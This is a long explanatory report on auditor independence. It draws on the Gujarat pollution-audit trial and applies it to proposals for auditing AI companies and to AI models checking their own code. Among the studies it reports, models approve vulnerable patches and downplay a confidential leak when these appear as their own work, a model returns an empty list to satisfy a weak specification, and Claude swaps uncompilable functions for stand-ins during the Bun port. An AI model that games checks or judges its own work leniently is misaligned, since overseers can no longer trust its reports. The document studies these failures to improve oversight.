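The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gas. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the limit, and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to please their clients would have had no reason to make clean plants look dirtier, so they probably invented many of the numbers without measuring anything.

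Across eight pollutants, the results for the two groups were:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| According to the re-checks | 55.7% | about 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | about 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | about 5.4 points |

The treatment column is approximate because it comes from adding up regression estimates. In the control group, 44.3% of readings were actually over the limit, so the auditors in effect hid about 65% of the violations (28.8 / 44.3). In the treatment group they hid about 14%. These are net figures, so if some auditors also reported violations that did not exist, more were hidden than these figures show.

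The treatment narrowed the gap by 23.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Most of the gap disappeared at treated plants, although they also knew their audit dates in advance and the re-checks were unannounced. This suggests that the gap did not arise mainly from plants cleaning up for the audit.

Some firms audited plants in both groups, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could also test whether the result arose because better auditors signed up for the better-paid work. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant than at a control plant. The gap was 15 points without limiting the comparison to the same firm. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, who was paying and whether anyone would check.

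The within-firm evidence is weaker on the amount of pollution reported. After subtracting the re-check readings, the estimate was 0.153 standard deviations (standard error 0.099), which is not statistically significant. That test used only about 1,100 readings, while the 18-point result used more than 13,000.

False reporting continued among the treated auditors, who put 39% of their particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

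### Effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants. Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits was 2.7 percentage points higher at treated plants, which was also not statistically significant.

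The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. Honest reports put these plants at risk of being closed or losing electricity, but changed little for the rest. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions when a plant was less than 1.5 times over a limit, and more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

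This result is less secure than the one on reporting because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers kept the high readings because the plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but warned that this relied on strong assumptions.

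### Which of the four changes mattered

In the trial, changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor worked as a package. Every treated plant got all three changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the trial does not show whether changing only who pays would work.

Duflo and colleagues doubted that any one of these reforms would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. With re-checks but no assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. If assigned auditors were paid too little, they could not afford to take the measurements. This is economic reasoning rather than a finding, but an earlier study supports part of it. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in Buenos Aires hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

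There is some non-random evidence on two parts of the treatment, pay for accuracy and re-checks. Pollution readings in the treated group's audit reports had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same moment. The evidence on re-checks comes from audit firms that worked in both groups. After a re-check of one of their plants, these firms reported more accurately at control plants, apparently because they realised that those might be checked too.

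Credit ratings provide two further comparisons, neither randomized. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agency that rates them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern makes the finding persuasive, because a difference in the agencies' methods would not obviously produce a larger gap for more valuable clients. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

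Governments have rarely acted on this kind of evidence. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of such a rule. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

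### Proposals to audit AI companies

The same design question arises for AI. Outside assessors who get non-public access to an AI company usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system in which auditors would get secure access to confidential information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover how a company uses AI internally, so they could in principle include its use of AI to verify its own code.

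The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with more reliance on information from the company | Recommended baseline for frontier AI companies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
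| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels mostly concern what the auditor can see. An auditor at AAL-2 might have learned about the 2016 change to MCAS, because the evidence was in Boeing's internal documents. But a Gujarat auditor with complete access to a plant could still write down a false number, so auditors' independence needs separate rules.

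Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties to the companies they audit. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and those companies, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, could revoke accreditation. They say payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies should be "urgently explored", but their eight recommended next steps do not include any particular model.

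Several of the people behind the proposal have an interest in the outcome. Some work for organisations that already assess AI models or for the AI Underwriting Company, which funds Brundage's institute, AVERI, according to Fortune (2026). Another AVERI funder, Fathom, is a nonprofit that campaigns for a different scheme based on licensed private verifiers.

### Licensed verifiers

Under Fathom's scheme, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to gain a trusted signal and more legal clarity. As with FAA delegation, supporters point to private expertise, and add that private bodies can update their standards faster than an agency can.

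The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. An article in Fortune (2026) defended the bill as a way to stop AI companies from judging their own work. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

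The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under these schemes, which would give the verifiers a financial reason to go easy on them. The Gujarat control group is good evidence for this objection. Its auditors competed for clients and could lose their official certification for cheating, yet they still hid most violations.

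### Did California's SB 813 become law?

The essay also incorrectly states that California's IVO bill, SB 813, failed this session. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, dated September 9. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and that it takes effect on January 1.

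The essay appeared before the Senate's final vote on August 30 and described an older version of the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), that version gave developers immunity from civil claims over AI that a private body had certified. The law as passed contains no such immunity. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but does not decide it.

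The final law also does not require developers to hire an IVO. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as no payment depends on the result. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence.

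The ban on paying for results removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the client to hire them again next year. Gujarat's audit fees were also part of the problem, because competition had pushed them below the cost of doing the work.

### The insurance alternative

AI Frontiers would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that approved a dangerous system would have to pay any resulting claims with its own capital. This resembles Gujarat's pay for accuracy, except that the correction comes from accidents rather than re-checks.

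That difference matters when accidents are rare and very large. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, an accident would cause $20 billion of damage, and a thorough check would reduce the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The check saves the public an average of $200 million a year (0.01 × $20 billion), but it saves the insurer only $10 million (0.01 × $1 billion). If the check costs $15 million, the insurer has no financial reason to do it.

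Insurers may not want the business anyway. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a wave of policy exclusions for AI and a lack of the loss data insurers need to set prices. It recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, similar to the one for nuclear power, and also licensing IVOs. Insurers and verifiers could therefore work together, with the insurer rather than the developer choosing the verifier, though the insurer would still have the limited incentive in the example above.

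### Which proposals use the features tested in Gujarat

| Feature of the trial | *Frontier AI Auditing* | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No, but standard terms to discourage shopping | No, the developer decides whether to hire one at all |
| Money does not come directly from the audited company | Wants alternatives explored | No, the company may pay |
| Independent re-checks of the auditor's work | Partly, through outside reviews of audit quality | Not required, though the state can end a designation |
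| Pay for accuracy | Not among its recommendations | No |

Neither adopts the package. According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act and the Connecticut pilot also let developers choose and pay their inspectors. Much of what the proposals do include, such as expertise requirements and the threat of losing a licence, was already in Gujarat's rules before the trial.

Another problem with SB 813 is that it is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report from an IVO can choose not to hire one. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory and plants could be closed for not submitting one, about 30% of plants failed to do so. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

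Copying the trial exactly would be difficult. The researchers had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, and random assignment means much less with only five firms. They also suggested that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as one surely would at an AI company.

Re-checks look more practical. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, which would let a second team rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of a model. A judgement about a company's safety culture would be much harder to re-check, because there is no equivalent of taking another reading at the same chimney.

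## Controlled tests: AI models checking code written by the same or related models

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired and paid them. Researchers can run a cheaper, better-controlled version of that experiment on an AI model by showing it the same code twice and changing only whether the conversation presents the code as the model's own work. They can then test the code to see whether the model judged it correctly.

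### Leniency toward a model's own code

Studies before 2025 had found that models used as judges tend to prefer their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own output, and linked this ability to its preference for that output. But a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of the same answers.

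For code, test results can serve as the reference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses them to calculate a bias coefficient for each pair of judge and author:

bias = average of (J − O) over all the author's programs

Here J is 1 if the judge accepts a program and 0 if it doesn't, and O is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If a model accepts 70 of the 100 programs it wrote and 50 of the 100 pass, its bias is +0.2. A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, as opposite errors did in the Gujarat accuracy score.

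Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the judged code fixed and changed how it reached the judge. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their main coding test, the models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects with tests that show whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) works. The researchers picked bugs that an older model had failed to fix, so that there would be plenty of wrong patches. A model then rated each patch for correctness in one of three arrangements:

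- **Fresh context.** The patch appears in a new conversation, in the user's message.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.

They measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it had written it in the same turn. It therefore ranked the wrong patch higher in about 1 pair out of 100 in a fresh context and about 11 out of 100 in the same turn. Outside a fresh context, ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

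When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own, so the wording of the prompt probably does not explain the result. Telling a model explicitly who had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Models were lenient mainly when they had written the code and the layout of the conversation implied that they had.

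The effect was larger for security. The researchers hid comments in the code that steered models into writing vulnerable patches, then asked the models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own work. In a simulation with company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

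A company could easily miss this problem if it tests its AI reviewer on a stored collection of other people's code, because the results will overstate how well the reviewer checks code it has just written.

The 0.99 in a fresh context is good news for self-checking because GPT-5 was rating GPT-5's patches. It is also surprisingly high, possibly because SWE-bench takes its bugs from public projects and the models saw the real fixes during training. They would not have that help with a company's private code.

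### When two models make the same mistake

A fresh context does not remove mistakes that the author and checker share. Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so counting how often they agree is a poor measure of these shared mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore adjusted for accuracy. They also used the probability that each model gave to the possible answers.

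Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. With four options and evenly spread errors, two unrelated models would match about a third of the time. Errors overlapped substantially more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. They also overlapped more between models that were individually accurate, which suggests that better models do not automatically make better checks on one another. Part of the overlap may come from the questions themselves, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

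In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt and five tries per prompt, which produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 40.8% that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

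Suppose two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of tests that both fail would be

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

The researchers compared this with the observed number O and divided the difference by its standard deviation:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

For example, if two programs each fail two tests out of ten, E is 0.4 and V is about 0.28. If they fail the same two, Z is 3. A Z of zero would mean the failures are unrelated.

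The average Z, which measures how far the overlap in two programs' failures exceeds chance, was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. Failures overlapped more between two programs from the same model than between programs from different models, and this gap doubled on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so a few difficult tests can push Z up even if the models have nothing else in common. This matters more to a statistician than to a user, because the fault gets past both models either way.

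The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem about shapes on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs contained the same mistaken shortcut. Counting failed tests can therefore understate how much the programs have in common.

To measure how much shared failures limit the benefit of voting, the researchers had groups of three programs vote on each test. Three programs from the same model achieved only 27% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were unrelated, and three from a mix of models achieved 44%. Overall reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.90. No combination beat the strongest single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when paired with GPT-4.1-mini.

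The finding that accurate models share more errors may well be compatible with this study, even though the stronger models here overlapped less with the others. Most of the others were weak, and a strong model avoids the simple errors that weak ones have in common. Pairs of strong models also gained only moderately from voting.

### The circle mistake

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately. Those programmers' programs failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance.

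Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents. They made 69 attempts using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those programs on a million random inputs. Of the 48, 27 never failed, including all those written by OpenAI's Codex. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

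Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test, which decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), which lie almost in a line, the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in different companies' models and in all three languages. Changing the supplier helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent.

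Voting looked more successful here. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that combining versions is useful, but it is weaker than it looks because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which is about 173 without it.

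One shared fault could explain almost all of the remaining failures. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, any group of three that includes at least two of them will also fail on those inputs. There are 153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 such groups, and 5,452 groups failed on at least one input. Voting therefore corrected faults that only one program had, but almost never corrected the shared one.

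Both experiments compare two authors, whereas a reviewer reads someone else's code. The results apply directly if a second model checks the code by writing its own version and comparing the outputs, since a fault that produces the same wrong output in both would go unnoticed. A reviewer reading the code might still spot the fault. The earlier result from GitHub, in which two companies' models together missed about a third of critical bugs, is closer to that situation.

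### Planting faults to test a specification

A proof is worth little if wrong programs also meet the specification. Researchers test for this by planting faults, a method called mutation testing:

1. Start with a program that passes a good set of tests.
2. Make copies of it, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.
3. Discard any copy that still passes the tests, because the change may be harmless.
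4. Check the remaining copies against the specification and count how many it accepts.

Suppose a model writes a vague specification for the refund function that requires only that the refund is never negative and never more than the fee. The table compares this specification with the exact formula for a $30 fee and a customer who cancels after 10 days.

| Program | Refund | Vague specification | Exact formula |
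|---|---|---|---|
| Original: F × (30 − d) / 30 | $20 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fault 1: F × d / 30 | $10 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Fault 2: always 0 | $0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Fault 3: F × (30 − d) / 15 | $40 | Rejects | Rejects |

The vague specification accepts two of the three faulty programs. The exact formula rejects all of them and gets a perfect score, although it still overpays customers who cancel at the end of February. Testing with planted faults cannot reveal that error, because it assumes the original program is correct.

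A variation alters the program's outputs instead of the program itself. *SpecRL* (2026) describes having a model propose plausible wrong outputs for each input, such as a number that is off by one, and scoring a specification by the share of them it rejects.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of why such scores are needed. A model wrote a specification for a short Java function that switches a letter between upper and lower case. The specification allowed any result for some inputs, but the proof tool OpenJML verified the function against it without errors. OpenJML also accepted an empty specification, which requires nothing. On a planted-fault score from 0 to 1, the model's specification got 0.36 and a precise one got 0.94. The empty one should have got 0 but got 0.09, because OpenJML failed to prove an unrelated range check in one faulty copy. A weak proof tool can therefore make a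 planted-fault score slightly too high.

Human-written specifications have gaps as well. In an example from *MutDafny* (2025), a verified program still verifies after a necessary block is deleted, even though it then always returns an empty list. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a model used such a gap. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates, and the specification required, roughly, that an item be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. The model returned an empty list. Both halves of the condition are then false for every item, so the condition holds, and the proof checker accepted the answer. Models also sometimes pass tests without doing the task.

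### How often model-written specifications let faults through

Zhang and Zhai (2026) provide the most informative measurement in *POSTCONDBENCH*. They collected 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects, with about 24 planted faults each, and had five models write postconditions for them. They counted a function's postconditions as correct if the real function never violated them during the tests, and as complete if they also rejected every planted fault.

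| Model | Correct | Complete | Complete, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 33% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 21% | 9% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11% | 4% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most specifications that held for the real code, but two-thirds of those accepted at least one faulty version. This standard is strict, because a specification that catches 23 of 24 faults still counts as incomplete, so the figures do not give the share of faulty programs that the specifications accept.

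Zhang and Zhai examined 50 missed faults and found that 78% came from specifications that constrained the return value too loosely, much like the vague refund specification. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from the code alone, 39% of its specifications were complete for functions under 20 lines, but only 8% for functions of 40 lines or more. Adding a short guide to the specification language raised the share of its specifications that were correct from 63% to 81%, but the share that were complete rose only from 21% to 28%. This suggests that syntax problems don't explain most of the incomplete specifications.

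Other experiments found much less of a problem. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 164 short programming exercises. Of the specifications the models wrote, 107 accepted every correct example, and the researchers could not show that any of these accepted one of the ten wrong outputs planted for each exercise. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) likewise reports no sign of vague specifications among 108 solved problems.

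The difference probably comes from the tasks. A short exercise leaves little room to be vague, whereas a function in a real project may change an object's state, call other code and return something complicated. Both reassuring results also leave out the problems on which a model failed at an earlier step. Yang and colleagues first had a model judge whether a specification accepted a wrong output, and attempted a formal proof only if the model's judgment was yes, so they may have missed some of these cases.

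Their results also show how easy it is to wrongly blame the specification for a failed proof. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications passed the whole procedure on only 28% of exercises. But with the same model doing the proofs, specifications written by human experts passed the step on correct examples only 30% of the time, so most of the failures must have come from the difficulty of the proofs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found the same pattern with another proof tool: 92% of model-written specifications kept the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the programs verified.

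Zhang and Zhai's models wrote specifications for functions that people had already written and tested, so these scores do not cover a model that writes both the program and its specification. In earlier work, GPT-4 produced verified programs together with their specifications for 58% of a set of simple tasks. Verification showed that these programs matched their specifications, but not that either was correct.

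### What separating the roles adds

The easiest way to separate the checker from the author is to start a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items (short programs, technical documents and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the items under four arrangements. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors found, precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and F1 combines the two.

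| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the item | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, also sees the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session beat all the alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and found that, in one of the three runs of the single review in the original session, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the fresh session was no longer significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), though it still beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). Song disclosed the problem and describes the other runs as unverified,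 so the study supports only modest conclusions.

Song's study also used planted errors, so the reviewer was never looking for its own mistakes. This makes it a poor test of leniency. The comparison by Khullar and colleagues is more convincing, and it found that moving GPT-5's review into a fresh context removed nearly all of the leniency with almost no drawback. But a reviewer that isn't lenient can still miss errors, and even the best arrangement in Song's study found barely a quarter of them.

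Using a different model to check code helps catch mistakes that the writer and checker would otherwise share, but only partly. In the voting experiment, it raised the result from 27% to 44%. It added nothing in the SWE-bench test, where a fresh context had already brought GPT-5 to 0.99. A company that can't do both at once should probably start with a fresh context, then add another company's model for code where a shared mistake would be serious.

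The evidence on writing the specification first is mostly indirect. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a method that tests a specification on examples before any model writes the code, and rejects it if it fails. For the refund, one example might be that cancelling a $30 subscription after 15 days returns $15. The vague specification allows any amount from $0 to $30, so a proof tool cannot derive $15 from it, and the method rejects it. If somebody who knows the calendar adds an example in which cancelling after all 28 days of February returns nothing, the exact formula fails too, because it gives $2. This is the only check in this part of the evidence that could catch the February error, and it could do so because the example did not come from the formula.

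Writing the specification before the code involves a trade-off, however. Zhang and Zhai had models write specifications from a description alone, from the code alone and from both. The gap between correctness and completeness was widest when models had only the description, and the code seemed to supply most of the precision. So a specification written first will often be vaguer, while one written from the code will describe more precisely whatever the code does, including its mistakes.

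### Why running the code tells a model more than rereading it

When a model rereads its own code, its verdict depends partly on the weights that produced the code, whereas running the code gives a result that does not depend on those weights. If the code calculates a refund of minus $1 after 31 days, running it shows that result whether or not the model predicted it, and the model can then work out what went wrong.

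This fits older research on self-correction, including a 2024 report by Huang and colleagues that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Results improve with feedback from a proof tool. SpecGen, a system that revises model-written specifications when verification fails, got 72.5% of 385 Java programs to verify, more than the methods its developers compared it with. That is progress in getting programs to verify, but the empty specification that OpenJML accepted shows that passing verification doesn't guarantee a good specification.

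A proof checker also cannot be lenient. Yang and colleagues had each model try to prove things about its own specifications and used the proof checker Rocq to decide whether each proof was valid. The strong models did no better on their own specifications. GPT-5's specifications passed on 7% of exercises when GPT-5 wrote the proofs, and on 15% when Gemini did. However, an attempt can fail because the specification is wrong or because the model did not find the proof.

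Tests can miss rare faults, because they cover only chosen inputs. The acceptance tests in the missile-defence experiment did useful work, since they caught nine programs that crashed or gave wrong answers. But a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a probability of

(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

of passing 200 random tests. The circle mistake would get through about nine times in ten.

In most of these experiments, the expected answers came from human-written reference programs or from a project's existing tests. A model that writes its own tests has no such outside source, as with the tests for the refund function.

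### What laboratory tasks leave out

The tasks in these experiments are small. Zhang and Zhai used functions that averaged about 30 lines, and chose them partly because existing tests covered nearly every line. A large system in use has parts that nobody has tested thoroughly, and its faults often lie in how the parts work together. The decline with length in Zhang and Zhai's results suggests that weak specifications would be more common in such systems, but does not show how much more common.

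Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones. Changing a sign or deleting a line produces a mistake in one place, whereas the circle mistake was a reasonable-looking method for the wrong problem. Checkers that catch most planted faults may do worse on mistakes like the circle one.

Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions, in which an agent works for hours and software condenses the earlier conversation to save space. Condensing could weaken the leniency by keeping less of the model's own work in view, or strengthen it by presenting earlier decisions as settled. AI companies have also since released stronger models than the newest ones in these experiments, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

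Nogueira and colleagues argue that failures would overlap at least as much in production as on contest problems, which are short and precisely stated and therefore a best case for independent failures. That does not quite follow, because a short problem has only a few places to go wrong, so failures are more likely to coincide than in a large system. But vague requirements make shared misreadings more likely. Contest problems cannot show which effect is stronger.

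The most important thing these tests omit is probably the environment where the code will run. A contest problem normally states everything needed to solve it, so the model that writes the code and the model that checks it both have all the relevant facts. The Ariane 5 reviewers, by contrast, had a specification that left out the trajectory. A test closer to that case would withhold one relevant fact about where the code will run and record how often the checking model asks for it.

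## Company reports: AI that writes and checks its developer's code

Laboratory tests of AI-written code mostly leave out the environment where the code will run. Reports from companies that put such code into their products can show which faults turn up in real use, but the company usually decides what to measure and keeps the data.

### How Claude translated Bun

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and users download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Its engineers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

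In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the port, which used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so it owned the code, employed Sumner and made the model. It also depended on the result, because Claude Code runs on Bun.

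Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. For each of the 1,448 Zig files, one instance wrote a Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
3. Groups of instances with the same roles fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
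4. They then fixed failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

Each reviewer worked in a fresh context, saw the change without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. This was a sensible design, because Khullar and colleagues had found that a fresh context removes most of a model's leniency toward its own code. In one example, the author's code passed a block of memory to a library, then released the memory before the library had finished using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

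The more important check was Bun's test suite, which makes almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it works the same way whether Bun is in Zig or Rust. It predates the port, so the expected results did not come from the instances that wrote the Rust. The old program also served as a very detailed specification. Few software projects start with such a test suite or specification, so a port is an unusually favourable case for developer-run AI verification.

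Sumner counted the port as ready to merge when every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He had reason to check because earlier, when the goal was to make the code compile, Claude had replaced functions that would not compile with stand-ins. A model in the laboratory experiments had similarly returned an empty list to satisfy a weak specification. Claude had also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both practices stopped within a few hours.

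The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about 96 lines a minute for 16 hours a day. He read a lot of the code next to the Zig original. For the rest, he relied on checking that the reviewing instances caught discrepancies and enforced the guide.

### Faults that appeared after the merge

Sumner merged the port on May 14, 2026. By July 8 he knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four:

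| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, but Rust's "debug_assert" drops that code from release builds | Live page updates broke in some React projects |
| The port used a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048 | The limit on stored long filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit it |
| A Rust conversion rejected an odd number of bytes, where the Zig code had ignored the last one | Reading certain text crashed the program |
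| The Rust version processed colour markers after inserting text, not before | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Debug builds, which developers use to look for mistakes, did not have the first fault, so only tests on a release build could have caught it.

The filename limit resembles the Ariane 5 overflow, because whether 270,272 is enough depends on how people use the program. A code comment described the 64 as a stand-in until a later phase of the port, but the reviewers let it stay, and evidently no test used enough filenames to reach the limit. The change also exposed an off-by-one error in a count, which the port had carried over from Zig and the old limit had made unreachable. Rust stopped the program when it hit this error, whereas the old release build on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

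Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but the count includes only those somebody had noticed, and it predates Bun's first stable release in Rust on August 20. Two weeks later, Bun (2026) announced a version that fixed 202 issues, although the total does not show how many came from the port.

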